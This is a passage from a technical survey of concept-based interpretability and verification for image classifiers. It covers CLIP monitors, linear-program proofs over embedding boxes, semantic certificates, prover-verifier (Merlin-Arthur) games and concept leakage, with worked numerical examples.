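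At the overall rates, the monitor would be of little use against ordinary mistakes. The ResNet misclassifies about 33 of every 1,000 images, and the monitor would flag five of those. It would also raise about 47 false alarms, so only one alarm in ten would indicate a real mistake.

CLIP could do the monitoring itself, since it classifies these images more accurately than the ResNet, but the researchers consider it too slow to run alongside another model. Their monitor needs only the map and the stored heatmaps. CLIP's accuracy also fell to 14.8% when they altered the brightness of the images.

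*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses thresholds again. It describes a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that has to follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. For each camera image, the monitor uses CLIP to determine whether the rover is on the path and whether it has encountered the cone, and a small automaton checks whether the sequence of results satisfies the requirement. Both statements can be true at once, or neither, so comparing them would not be enough. The monitor therefore counts each statement as true if its similarity to the image exceeds 0.4. That value may not suit other images or prompts, since the best thresholds in *CLIPping the Limits* correspond to cosines of only 0.22 to 0.26.

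## Proving that a rule holds throughout a region of activation space

The previous section reported how often comparisons such as wheels > ears held on test images. Suppose one of them held for all 474 trucks that the ResNet classified correctly. Even if these photographs were a random sample, the comparison could fail for up to 0.6% of other trucks (at 95% confidence), and an attacker could search for such failures. A proof would rule out failures for every input in a region.

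### From pixels to embeddings

A proof about pixels has to cover what every layer of the network does to every image in the region. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Most image networks contain many units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit can behave in either of these two ways, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

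Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, distinguish incomplete from complete verification methods. Incomplete methods compute bounds instead of exact values, so they are faster but can fail to prove a true statement. Complete methods keep dividing the region into smaller parts until they reach an exact answer. Mangal and colleagues note that many existing methods struggle with networks of millions of parameters, and avoid the problem by starting the proof at the embedding.

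Their justification is a theorem. Let B be a set of images, and let Z(B) be the set of embeddings that the encoder computes from them. The head is the part of the network after the embedding. For any rule in their language Con-spec,

the network satisfies the rule on B ⇔ the head satisfies the rule on Z(B)

The head receives only the embedding, so the predicted class depends on the image only through the embedding. The concept scores do too, because the affine map computes them from the ResNet's embedding. Every comparison and every statement about the class is therefore true of an image exactly when it is true of the image's embedding. Joining such statements with "not", "and" and "or" preserves this equivalence, so it also holds for whole rules.

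The theorem relies on this way of scoring concepts. If CLIP's image encoder computed the scores directly from the picture, a proof about the ResNet would have to cover both encoders. The theorem is still difficult to apply because nobody can write down Z(B) for a set such as "all photographs of trucks". In practice, Mangal and colleagues replace Z(B) with a box, in which each entry of the embedding can vary between a lower and an upper bound.

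### The rule as a set of linear constraints

To prove "if the model predicts truck, wheels is stronger than ears", a solver looks for an embedding that breaks the rule. Let z be the ResNet's embedding, Mz + d the mapped embedding in CLIP's space, and u the wheels direction minus the ears direction, both scaled to length 1. A counterexample has to satisfy three sets of constraints:

- It lies in the box, so lowᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ highᵢ for every entry i.
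- The model predicts truck, so (a_truck − a_k) · z + (b_truck − b_k) ≥ 0 for every other class k, where the a are the head's weights and the b its biases.
- Ears is at least as strong as wheels, so u · (Mz + d) ≤ 0.

If no embedding satisfies all the constraints, the rule holds throughout the box. For the ResNet18, the constraints are 512 pairs of bounds, nine class conditions and one comparison. They are all linear, because the head is a single linear layer and the length of the mapped embedding cancels out of the comparison. Linear programs of this size are easy to solve. Checking a head with non-linear layers would require a more powerful solver.

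The solver can also find the worst counterexample by minimizing u · (Mz + d). If the minimum is negative, its absolute value is the largest violation, which Mangal and colleagues call ε. Because the embedding's length was cancelled from the comparison, this expression has the same sign as the difference between the two cosines, but its size grows with that length, so ε is not itself a difference between two cosines.

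A rule in the other direction, such as "if wheels is stronger than ears, the model predicts truck", takes more work to prove. A counterexample is any point where wheels is stronger than ears but at least one of the nine other classes scores at least as high as truck. One can solve a separate linear program for each of those classes or add yes-or-no variables to a single program. Mangal and colleagues say they also tried rules of this kind, but they report results only for rules from class to concepts.

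### A small case

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, wheels > ears holds if

0.4z₁ − 0.8z₂ > 0

Suppose we have three photographs of trucks with the embeddings (2, 0), (3, 0.5) and (4, 1.5). The left side of the comparison is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so all three satisfy it. The smallest box containing them has z₁ between 2 and 4 and z₂ between 0 and 1.5.

A linear expression reaches its minimum over such a region at a corner. Without a class condition, the minimum is −0.4, at (2, 1.5). Now suppose that the truck logit is z₁ and the cat logit is z₂ + 1, so the model predicts truck if z₁ ≥ z₂ + 1. This condition cuts off one corner of the box and creates two new ones:

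| Corner | 0.4z₁ − 0.8z₂ | Meets the class condition? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| (4, 0) | 1.6 | yes |
| (4, 1.5) | 0.4 | yes |
| (2, 1.5) | −0.4 | no |
| (2, 1), new | 0 | yes |
| (2.5, 1.5), new | −0.2 | yes |

The minimum rises to −0.2, so the rule still fails. The counterexample (2.5, 1.5) combines a fairly low z₁ with the highest z₂. In the photographs the two entries rise together, so there may be no truck with this embedding. But the box lets each entry vary independently, and it is the solver's only information about which embeddings are realistic.

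A smaller box can make the proof succeed. If z₂ is at most 0.9, the minimum is 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08, and the rule holds throughout the box. But this box no longer contains the photograph's embedding, (4, 1.5).

### Results for the ResNet18

For the ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues used the affine map described earlier (R² = 0.786) and the comparisons that had passed their 95% threshold on the training images. A proof for all possible inputs would have been too demanding, since most arrays of pixels are not meaningful pictures. They therefore drew boxes around the embeddings of RIVAL10 images, taking the lowest and highest value of each entry, and chose the images in three ways:

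- All images that the model assigns to a class, whether rightly or wrongly.
- Only the images of the class that the model classifies correctly.
- Smaller groups of images within a class that share a pattern of neuron activations. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The solver, SCIP, took at most a few seconds per rule. This approach avoids nearly all the computation needed for a proof from pixels, but far fewer proofs succeed. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every rule. Each contained a single embedding, with every lower bound equal to its upper bound, so a proof for the box shows no more than a test of that one image. In the other small boxes, the rules that held varied from box to box, and Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

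Violations were smaller in the boxes around correctly classified images than in those around all images assigned to the class, and smaller still in the boxes for groups of images. Mangal and colleagues expected this because a model should follow more of the rules when its prediction is right. But even if that explanation is wrong, the largest violation in the box for correctly classified images can't exceed the largest in the box for the whole class, because the first box lies inside the second. Comparing the box for correct predictions with boxes around equally many randomly chosen images could test their explanation.

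The size of a violation is also hard to interpret, because ε measures the worst case, not how often a rule fails. In the small case above, the rule has a violation of 0.2 although all three photographs satisfy it. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless infer that, when the model predicts truck, rectangular > patterned is likely to hold because it had the smallest violation among the rules for trucks, and that wheels > coloured eyes is less likely to hold because it had a large one.

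### Results for CLIP

In an appendix, Mangal and colleagues apply the same method to CLIP as a classifier. CLIP's class conditions compare cosines, and the length of the image embedding cancels from each comparison, so these conditions are linear too. Here each box is centred on the average embedding of a class and extends γ standard deviations either way in each dimension.

The solver found a counterexample to every rule that Mangal and colleagues tested for trucks and cars, even in the smallest box (γ = 0.25). The violation there was around 0.3, and it grew to about 6 for γ = 2. The difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2, so ε must use a different scale. The researchers suggest checking a version of the comparison that tolerates small violations.

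One test of whether the boxes represent real images was to generate pictures from the average embedding for cars. The pictures were imperfect but had recognizable features of cars. This supports the choice of centre, but the counterexamples come from the edges of the boxes.

The boxes may also miss most real images. If the 512 entries were independent and normally distributed, each would lie within two standard deviations of its average 95.4% of the time, but all of them would do so for only about one image in 20 billion. The entries of real embeddings are correlated, which raises this share, but a box with γ = 2, already too large for the proofs to succeed, could still exclude most of the car photographs the proofs are meant to cover.

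### What a successful proof leaves open

If the solver finds no counterexample in a box, it has proved that, for every embedding in the box that the head classifies as a truck, the mapped embedding has a higher cosine similarity with CLIP's wheels direction than with its ears direction. Embeddings that no image produces do not weaken this result, but they make it harder to obtain because the solver must rule out counterexamples among them too.

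New images are a more serious problem, because the proof does not cover an image whose embedding lies outside the box. If the box is drawn from the lowest and highest values in n images, a new image has about a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside it on any given entry. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so the chance is roughly one in a thousand. But an embedding has 512 entries, and it lies outside the box if even one of them is out of bounds. If the entries were independent, almost four in ten new trucks would fall outside. Correlation between entries would probably lower this figure. A classifier could at least check at run time whether an embedding lies in the box and report when the proof does not apply.

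The proof also assumes that the concept directions are correct. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only for the meaning that CLIP and the map give each concept, and no solver can check whether that meaning is right.

The proof also does not show that the model predicts truck because of the wheels. In the smaller box of the worked example, wheels > ears holds for every embedding, whatever the class. The rule would therefore be true of any head, even one that predicted truck whenever the ears score was high. Running the solver again without the class condition is a useful check. If the comparison still holds everywhere, the proof has not used the classifier.

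Canizales and colleagues test which concepts cause a prediction by erasing concepts from an embedding and running the head again. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. With the 300 concepts they use for the ResNet18, fully checking a set of two would mean trying every combination of the other 298. They reduce this to a single run by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

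The results depend on how one erases a concept. For correctly classified cars, the same search algorithm found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image with one method and 92 with another. Erasing a concept can also change the strength of others or create an embedding that no image would produce, as can happen at the corners of a box in activation space. This approach gives more direct evidence about causes than an implication does, but its guarantee also depends on assumptions.

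### Certificates for a gradual change

A proof can also start from one real image and follow a single change to it. Yang and colleagues do this for CLIP classifiers. They ask how far one can strengthen a property, such as "triangular" for a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings), before the predicted class changes. Their method works as follows:

1. Two prompts describe the change, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their text embeddings span a plane.
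2. The method splits the image embedding into a part in this plane and a part perpendicular to it.
3. It rotates the part in the plane towards the second prompt and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The angle φ measures how far the change has gone.
4. It calculates every angle at which two classes are level, and sorts these angles. Between two neighbouring angles, the predicted class cannot change.

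The fourth step needs no search, because the margin between two classes always has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C follow from the image and text embeddings. For example, if the margin is 0.3 cos φ − 0.4 sin φ + 0.1, it starts at 0.4 and reaches zero at φ = 48.4°. If the change runs from 0° to 60° and no other class interferes, the prediction stays the same for 81% of the way.

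For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stayed correct for the first 77% of the change towards "triangular" and then became samosa. With the prompt "on a plate", the prediction never changed. These intervals are exact, and the method requires no training images of the change. But each certificate covers only one path, so separate certificates for "triangular" and "soft" do not cover gyoza that are both.

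The certificate also assumes that rotating the embedding matches how it changes when the object becomes more triangular. Yang and colleagues allow for a limited mismatch. If the real embedding is always within a distance δ of the path, the margin between two classes can be wrong by at most δ times the distance between their text embeddings. Suppose that this distance is 1 in the example and δ is 0.1. The prediction is then certain only while the margin exceeds 0.1, which lowers the limit from 48.4° to 36.9°. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the user, because estimating it would require further annotation.

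They tested the paths against sequences of images in which the property gradually increases. For each sequence, they fitted a reference path to the image embeddings and measured the share of that path on which the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between this share and the certified share. ExactLine, an earlier method, follows a straight line between two images. The end of the path comes from a prompt in the text version and from a reference picture in the image version.

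| Photographs and change | ExactLine | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Flowers, shape | 23.5 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

Yang and colleagues say their method consistently does better than ExactLine. The image version did better in nearly all of their tests, but the text version did slightly worse in a few, including aircraft backgrounds. For aircraft seen from different angles, both versions were off by more than a quarter of the path. The test is also somewhat circular, since CLIP itself ordered the real photographs by their similarity to the prompts. Many other entries were zero, but Yang and colleagues caution that this may only mean the prediction never changed along the reference path.

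### Searching for images that break a rule

A solver that searches embeddings can return a counterexample that matches no image. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching among the pixels instead, so that every counterexample is an input the network can receive. They use soft logic to turn a rule such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" into a single number, in order to find a tiny change that breaks the rule.

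With product logic, the violation of the stop-sign rule is

red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

For an ordinary stop sign with the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the violation is 0.036. If an attack lowers the stop-sign score to 0.2 and leaves the concept scores unchanged, the violation rises to 0.576. If the attack also lowers the octagon score to 0.1, the violation is only 0.072, because the network no longer detects the rule's condition. The formula has a gradient, so existing attack methods can maximize it by adjusting the pixels. Dankworth and Schwalbe show that any logical rule can be split into implications from concepts to classes, and that breaking one of these implications breaks the rule.

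Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest comparing this attack with one that targets only the class and one that targets only the concepts. If attacks on the class usually make the concepts disappear too, the weakness lies in detecting the concepts; if the concepts remain, it lies in how the network uses them. They expect the concepts to be easier to attack because concept detectors are imperfect.

The paper proposes experiments on digits, traffic signs and ImageNet but reports no results. It notes that retraining the network on the images found could stop the attached concept classifiers from working. A failed search also does not guarantee that no such image exists, since a better attack might find one. A successful attack may reveal a fault in a concept classifier, such as one that still detects red after the sign has turned grey.

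### Safety arguments built on concepts

Road-vehicle standards require engineers who want to use a classifier in a car to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A list of proved or broken rules is not enough. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built part of a safety case around a concept bottleneck model for traffic signs. The model is part of a system that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign.

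One study described 43 types of traffic sign with 43 concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols, giving each type its own combination. A requirement such as "detect roadwork signs" could then specify that the model must find enough of the signs and recognize their white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol often enough. These requirements are checked on a test set, so the evidence that the model meets them is statistical.

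Using concepts reduced accuracy. Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck model classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, compared with 99.1% for a standard network. Its detection rate for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute part of the loss to thresholding the concept scores at 0.5, which they did to prevent leakage.

The thresholds also make one useful property easy to prove. The final stage receives only 43 yes-or-no values, and every sign of a given type has the same correct values. One can therefore run the final stage on the 43 correct combinations and confirm that each gives the right class. If so, the model is right about every image whose concepts it gets right, without any assumption about boxes or embeddings. The test results come close to showing this already:

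| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

If the 12,288 images include at least one of each type, the zero in the table holds for all images, not just the test set. All remaining errors must then come from the concept predictor, and nothing has been proved about it.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose checking for the model's mistakes at run time. Every sign in the dataset has exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. The check would flag any prediction that breaks one of these constraints. In one example, the model missed the colours and shape of a partly shaded priority-road sign and predicted "no entry". The check would have caught this mistake because the model had detected no main colour or shape.

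They also measure how severe a failure is by counting the wrong concepts in each prediction. This helps to find badly degraded images, such as an ice warning with seven wrong concepts, but it does not measure danger. Their best model misclassified only one roadwork sign, and the only concept it got wrong was the construction symbol. The remaining concepts are exactly those of a yield sign, which is what the model predicted. The mistake breaks none of the constraints, and no other check on the thresholded concepts could have caught it without also rejecting real yield signs.

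## Classifiers in which one network selects concepts and another decides

The final stage of the traffic-sign model had only 43 yes-or-no inputs, so a developer could run it on every correct combination. This is impossible for a neural network that takes thousands of continuous concept scores. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that finding a small set of inputs that determines such a network's output is also very hard, even approximately. A developer can instead have a selector network pick a few concepts for each image and a separate network compute the class from these alone. The developer then measures how often a misleading selection leads to a wrong class.

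### Why the selection needs an adversary

Training the two networks only for accuracy is not enough, because the selector can learn to signal the class through its choice of concept. Suppose the selector in the toy example may show one score per photograph. It could show the metallic score for every truck and the ears score for every cat, and the deciding network could then classify each photograph by which concept it receives, ignoring the score's value. Every prediction would be right, but the selector would have made the decision. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe the same problem for text, where a selector could mark a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

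The remedy is to train another selector that tries to cause wrong answers. It could show the deciding network a truck's score for "ears", and a network that relied on the code would answer "cat". Wäldchen and colleagues call the helpful selector Merlin, the adversarial one Morgana and the deciding network Arthur, after a type of proof system in complexity theory. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which selector produced it, and Arthur may answer "don't know".

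This is a prover-verifier game, a design that Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced for neural networks. A prover tries to convince a verifier of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In complexity theory, a verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. For a classifier, both become rates that one can measure on test images:

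- Completeness is the share of images for which Arthur gives the correct class when it receives Merlin's selection.
- Soundness is the share of images for which Arthur gives the correct class or declines to answer when it receives Morgana's selection.

Neither soundness nor completeness means much alone, because Arthur could reach 100% soundness by always declining, and the code in the toy example reaches 100% completeness with a soundness of zero.

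Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover must commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to reveal nothing about the answer. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the input, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound strategies.

### From two error rates to a bound

Wäldchen and colleagues showed that high completeness and soundness imply, under certain conditions, that Merlin's selections are informative by themselves. Their theorem covers two classes and uses the precision of a feature, the probability that another image with the same feature belongs to the same class. If 90 trucks and 10 cats share a feature, its precision for a truck is 0.9. If the two classes are equally common, a feature unrelated to the class has a precision of 0.5.

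Let P be the average precision of the features that Merlin selects. The theorem is

P ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B), with r = κ/α

where ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s the soundness error, each for the class where it is larger. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. The numbers κ and α describe the dataset and the adversary.

If ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.01 and the classes are equally common, then for r = 1 the average precision is at least 0.94, and the features carry at least 0.67 of the one bit needed to identify the class. The bound on precision falls to 0.85 for r = 10 and to 0.44 for r = 100. Uninformative features would achieve a precision higher than 0.44, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for r = 100.

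The relative success rate, α, corrects for a weak adversary. Some images contain a feature that Merlin uses as evidence for the other class. The rate compares how often Morgana misleads Arthur on such images with how often Merlin convinces Arthur on images where the feature supports the right class. If Morgana usually fails, α is small and the bound is low.

The number κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, covers a peculiarity of some datasets. Imagine 14 pictures in two classes:

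| | Six pictures with | One picture with |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | one fish each, all different | six different fruits |
| Class B | one of those fruits each | all six fish |

Each fish occurs once in class A and once in class B, so its precision is 0.5. But Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur can choose the class based on which he sees. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. The other twelve pictures contain nothing misleading for Morgana to show. With κ equal to 6, the bound on precision is 0.36, which is below the true value of 0.5.

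Unlike the earlier analysis by Chang and colleagues, the theorem does not require perfect players or independent features. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that κ is small for a complex dataset, so they assume it is. They tested the assumption on pairs of handwritten digits, where many images share the selected pixels, so precision can be measured directly. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels but much too low when Merlin could show only a few.

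They also tested whether the game exposes a hidden rule. Using census records, they trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin show one entry per person, and penalized Merlin for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which entry it was shown. When the training also required high soundness, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty prevented this, but accuracy then dropped to 45%, close to chance.

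For this test, the researchers had removed the entries for marital status and relationship. Both correlate with sex in the data, so Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex when they were present. An adversary that can break an arbitrary code cannot break a correlation that holds in the data.

### The Neural Concept Verifier

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, play the same game with concept scores. Turan and colleagues posted a first version in July 2025, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their classifier, NCV, works as follows:

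1. A concept extractor, which stays fixed, computes the concept scores. For photographs, these are CLIP's cosine similarities between the image and 10,000 phrases, the most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. For computer-generated scenes, another pretrained model separates the objects and describes them with 64 values in total.
2. Merlin, a small neural network, reads all the scores, keeps 32 of them (12 for the generated scenes) and sets the rest to zero.
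3. Arthur, another non-linear network, computes the class from the remaining scores or declines.

Morgana has the same architecture as Merlin and takes part only in training and testing. Let p_y be the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and p_⊥ the probability that it gives to declining. The training uses two losses:

L_Merlin = −log p_y, computed on Merlin's selection

L_Morgana = −log(p_y + p_⊥), computed on Morgana's selection

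Turan and colleagues write the loss for Morgana in a longer form that simplifies to this one. Merlin learns to lower its loss and Morgana to raise its own, while Arthur learns to lower the weighted sum

(1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana

Keeping exactly 32 scores provides no useful gradient, so Merlin and Morgana train with graded weights on all concepts, while Arthur trains on the final selections.

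The weight γ strongly affects soundness. With γ = 0, Arthur never learns from Morgana's selections, and soundness was 37.9% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 10.4% on ImageNet. With every positive value tested, soundness rose to nearly 100%, while completeness hardly changed.

### Why concepts are easier to select than pixels

A set of 32 CLIP scores can describe a photograph much better than 32 pixels, because each score summarizes the whole image, while a single pixel carries almost no information about the class and its meaning depends on its neighbours. Training is also faster, because the extractor processes each image only once and the game then involves small networks and a list of numbers. Training took about 5 hours on ImageNet, compared with 3 days for the same game played with pixels, and about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with more than a day.

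The pixel version did much worse on photographs. Its completeness was 35.1% on ImageNet, compared with 67.0% for NCV, and 15.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.3%. Its soundness was still above 96% on both, mostly because Arthur declined to classify the image or happened to be right.

However, the pixel budgets were very tight. Merlin could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of about 50,000 on ImageNet. On the generated scenes, where it could show 9% of the pixels, completeness was about 97%. The results support the use of concepts, but the size of the gap depends on these settings.

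### Accuracy with a few concepts per image

Turan and colleagues compared NCV with a standard ResNet and two concept bottleneck models (CBMs), one whose rule is linear and one whose rule is a small neural network. COCOLogic contains photographs classified by logical combinations of objects. In CLEVR-Hans, the classes are combinations of objects in generated scenes, such as a small cube with a small metal sphere. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for NCV is its completeness.

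| Dataset | ResNet | Linear CBM | Non-linear CBM | NCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 98.7 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.9 |

NCV's soundness was 97.9% on COCOLogic and at least 99.9% on the other four datasets.

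The gap between the linear CBM and NCV is largest on COCOLogic and the seven-class scenes, where the class depends on combinations of concepts. In a small test, Turan and colleagues gave a linear rule and a small neural network the correct shapes and colours of up to four objects and had each judge whether exactly one object was blue. The linear rule was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the neural network.

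However, most of NCV's advantage on the generated scenes comes from the non-linear rule, since the non-linear CBM did nearly as well. On photographs, NCV and the CBMs also used different scores. The CBMs received a sparse encoding that describes each image with a few phrases, while Merlin could choose from all 10,000 similarities.

This difference probably explains much of NCV's lead on CIFAR-100. Before the game began, Turan and colleagues trained Arthur on all 10,000 similarities, and it reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy in the game with 32 concepts was therefore 3 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 10 points lower on ImageNet. A CBM with the same similarities would be a fairer comparison, as would a list of random words, since random concepts did surprisingly well in several models with linear rules.

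Turan and colleagues also report that NCV scored 83.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.8% for the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a logical rule for each input. But they trained the reasoner's image encoder from scratch, while NCV used CLIP.

The number of concepts strongly affects accuracy. On ImageNet, completeness was 56.0% with 4 concepts, 61.0% with 8, 64.6% with 16 and 69.0% with 64. Training was unstable on CIFAR-100 with 8 concepts, where completeness had a standard deviation of 22 points across ten runs.

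### The shortcut test

The original CLEVR-Hans training images contain shortcuts. For example, grey cubes are linked to one class in the training images but not in the test images. Turan and colleagues added varying numbers of clean images, which lack the shortcut, to the training and validation data. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images.

| Clean images added | Non-linear CBM, 3 classes | NCV, 3 classes | Non-linear CBM, 7 classes | NCV, 7 classes |
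|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| 105 (1%) | 94.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 525 (5%) | 96.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 2,100 (20%) | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

The paper says that NCV had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the non-linear CBM did slightly better on three classes without clean images. The linear CBM was worse than both throughout.

The pattern fits how the adversary works. If grey cubes always accompany one class in training, Morgana has no image in which a grey cube would mislead Arthur. A hundred clean images include some. The game can therefore make better use of a few counterexamples, but only if the training data contain them.

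### How much the soundness rate guarantees

A soundness of 99.9% means that one trained network rarely found a misleading selection, but many such selections could still exist. On ImageNet, Morgana is a two-layer network that picks 32 of 10,000 concepts in a single step, and a search tailored to each image might succeed more often. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness applies to the kind of adversary they trained. They argue heuristically that α is not tiny because Merlin and Morgana have the same architecture, but they do not estimate α.

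Anil and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they froze the verifier after training and then either kept training the prover or optimized its messages directly for each input. The verifier had to classify a plus sign in a small image as red or blue but could view only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to indicate where to look. It withstood about 99% or more of the attempts to mislead it, while a verifier trained only with a helpful prover failed every time. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their own Morgana, which would have to be at least as powerful as the company's Merlin.

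Later work on language models has the same restriction. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) defines soundness only against provers from the same model family. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the adversary the correct answer, so it does not have to solve the problem before arguing for a wrong answer.

The bound on precision is also of little use for most of these experiments. Because the theorem covers two classes, Turan and colleagues apply it to each class against all others. On ImageNet, the other classes make up 99.9% of the images, so even uninformative concepts have an average precision of 99.8%. The bound can never exceed the completeness for the class, which averages 67%, so for a typical ImageNet class it guarantees less precision than uninformative concepts already have. With three equally common classes,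 uninformative concepts would reach only 56%, so the bound could be useful for the smaller set of generated scenes.

Even there, the lemma that Turan and colleagues rely on does not support their suggested bound on κ, which is the number of concepts an image may have active, for example under a fixed selection size. The lemma counts the different features an image contains, and in their setting a feature is a whole selection. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 values out of 64. The true κ may be far smaller than that.

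Measuring precision directly fails for photographs too. Two images share a feature only if all 32 selected scores are exactly equal, which almost never happens with CLIP similarities. On a finite test set, nearly every selection would match only its own image and appear perfectly precise, whatever the concepts were. Turan and colleagues cite this rarity as a reason they don't compute the bound. They call the theory a "theoretical lens" and do not claim a certificate for any of their datasets.

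### What the selected concepts explain

A user of NCV sees which 32 concepts Arthur received but not how it combined them. Arthur is a neural network with hundreds of hidden units, so the user cannot see whether "rodeo" counted for or against "cowboy hat", or mattered only together with "boots". Turan and colleagues present the game as a wrapper that could go around any concept-level classifier, which would include an interpretable one, but purely linear networks did consistently worse in their preliminary experiments.

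Merlin's choice is equally hard to interpret, and it depends on all 10,000 scores. The 32 selected scores are therefore not a sufficient explanation in the formal sense. Another image could have the same 32 scores but differ in the others, which could lead Merlin to select different concepts and Arthur to predict a different class. If both images belonged to the same class and soundness held against every possible selection, Arthur could at worst decline to classify one of them. The measured rate supports this only for the selections that Morgana tried.

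Some of the concepts are also class names. For ImageNet's "candle", the most frequently selected concepts were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". They included "crate" for the class "crate" and "websites" for "web site". Turan and colleagues say that they deliberately left class names in a general-purpose vocabulary, and that neither Merlin nor Arthur receives the label. Merlin still has to find an informative subset of 10,000 similarities.

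The reply is correct, but it does not make the explanation more informative. If the score for "candle" largely determines the class "candle", CLIP has done most of the recognition before the game begins, and the user learns little about which visible properties mattered. Removing class names and their close synonyms from the vocabulary would show how much accuracy depends on them. Turan and colleagues chose their published examples from classes with clearly meaningful selections, and say the concepts are harder to interpret for some other classes.

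## Testing whether the class is decided from the displayed concept scores

A high "candle" score obviously reveals the class "candle". A score with an ordinary name such as "wheels" can also reveal the class, but a user is much less likely to notice.

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish trucks from cars, both of which have wheels. Its concept predictor gives every truck a wheels score of 0.87 and every car a score of 0.83. Both values mean that wheels are present, so the user sees the same explanation for either class. But the rule can use the difference. With the margin

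ℓ_truck − ℓ_car = 100 × (wheels − 0.85)

a truck gets 2 and a car gets −2, so every prediction is right, but only because of leakage.

Joint training favors such a code. Lowering a car's wheels score from 0.87 to 0.83 raises the concept loss by only 0.05. The class loss per photograph would be 0.69 with random guessing between the two classes, and the code reduces it to 0.13. For one truck and one car, the class loss falls by 1.13, so the code lowers the total loss unless the concept loss has a weight λ of about 24 or more. Concept accuracy stays perfect, since 0.83 and 0.87 both lie above the threshold.

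### Leakage without joint training

Training the concept predictor before it receives any information about the classes does not necessarily prevent its scores from carrying extra information about them, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so both concepts were absent from every image and useless for any task. They then trained another network to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

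The "4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs between a 7 and a 9. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

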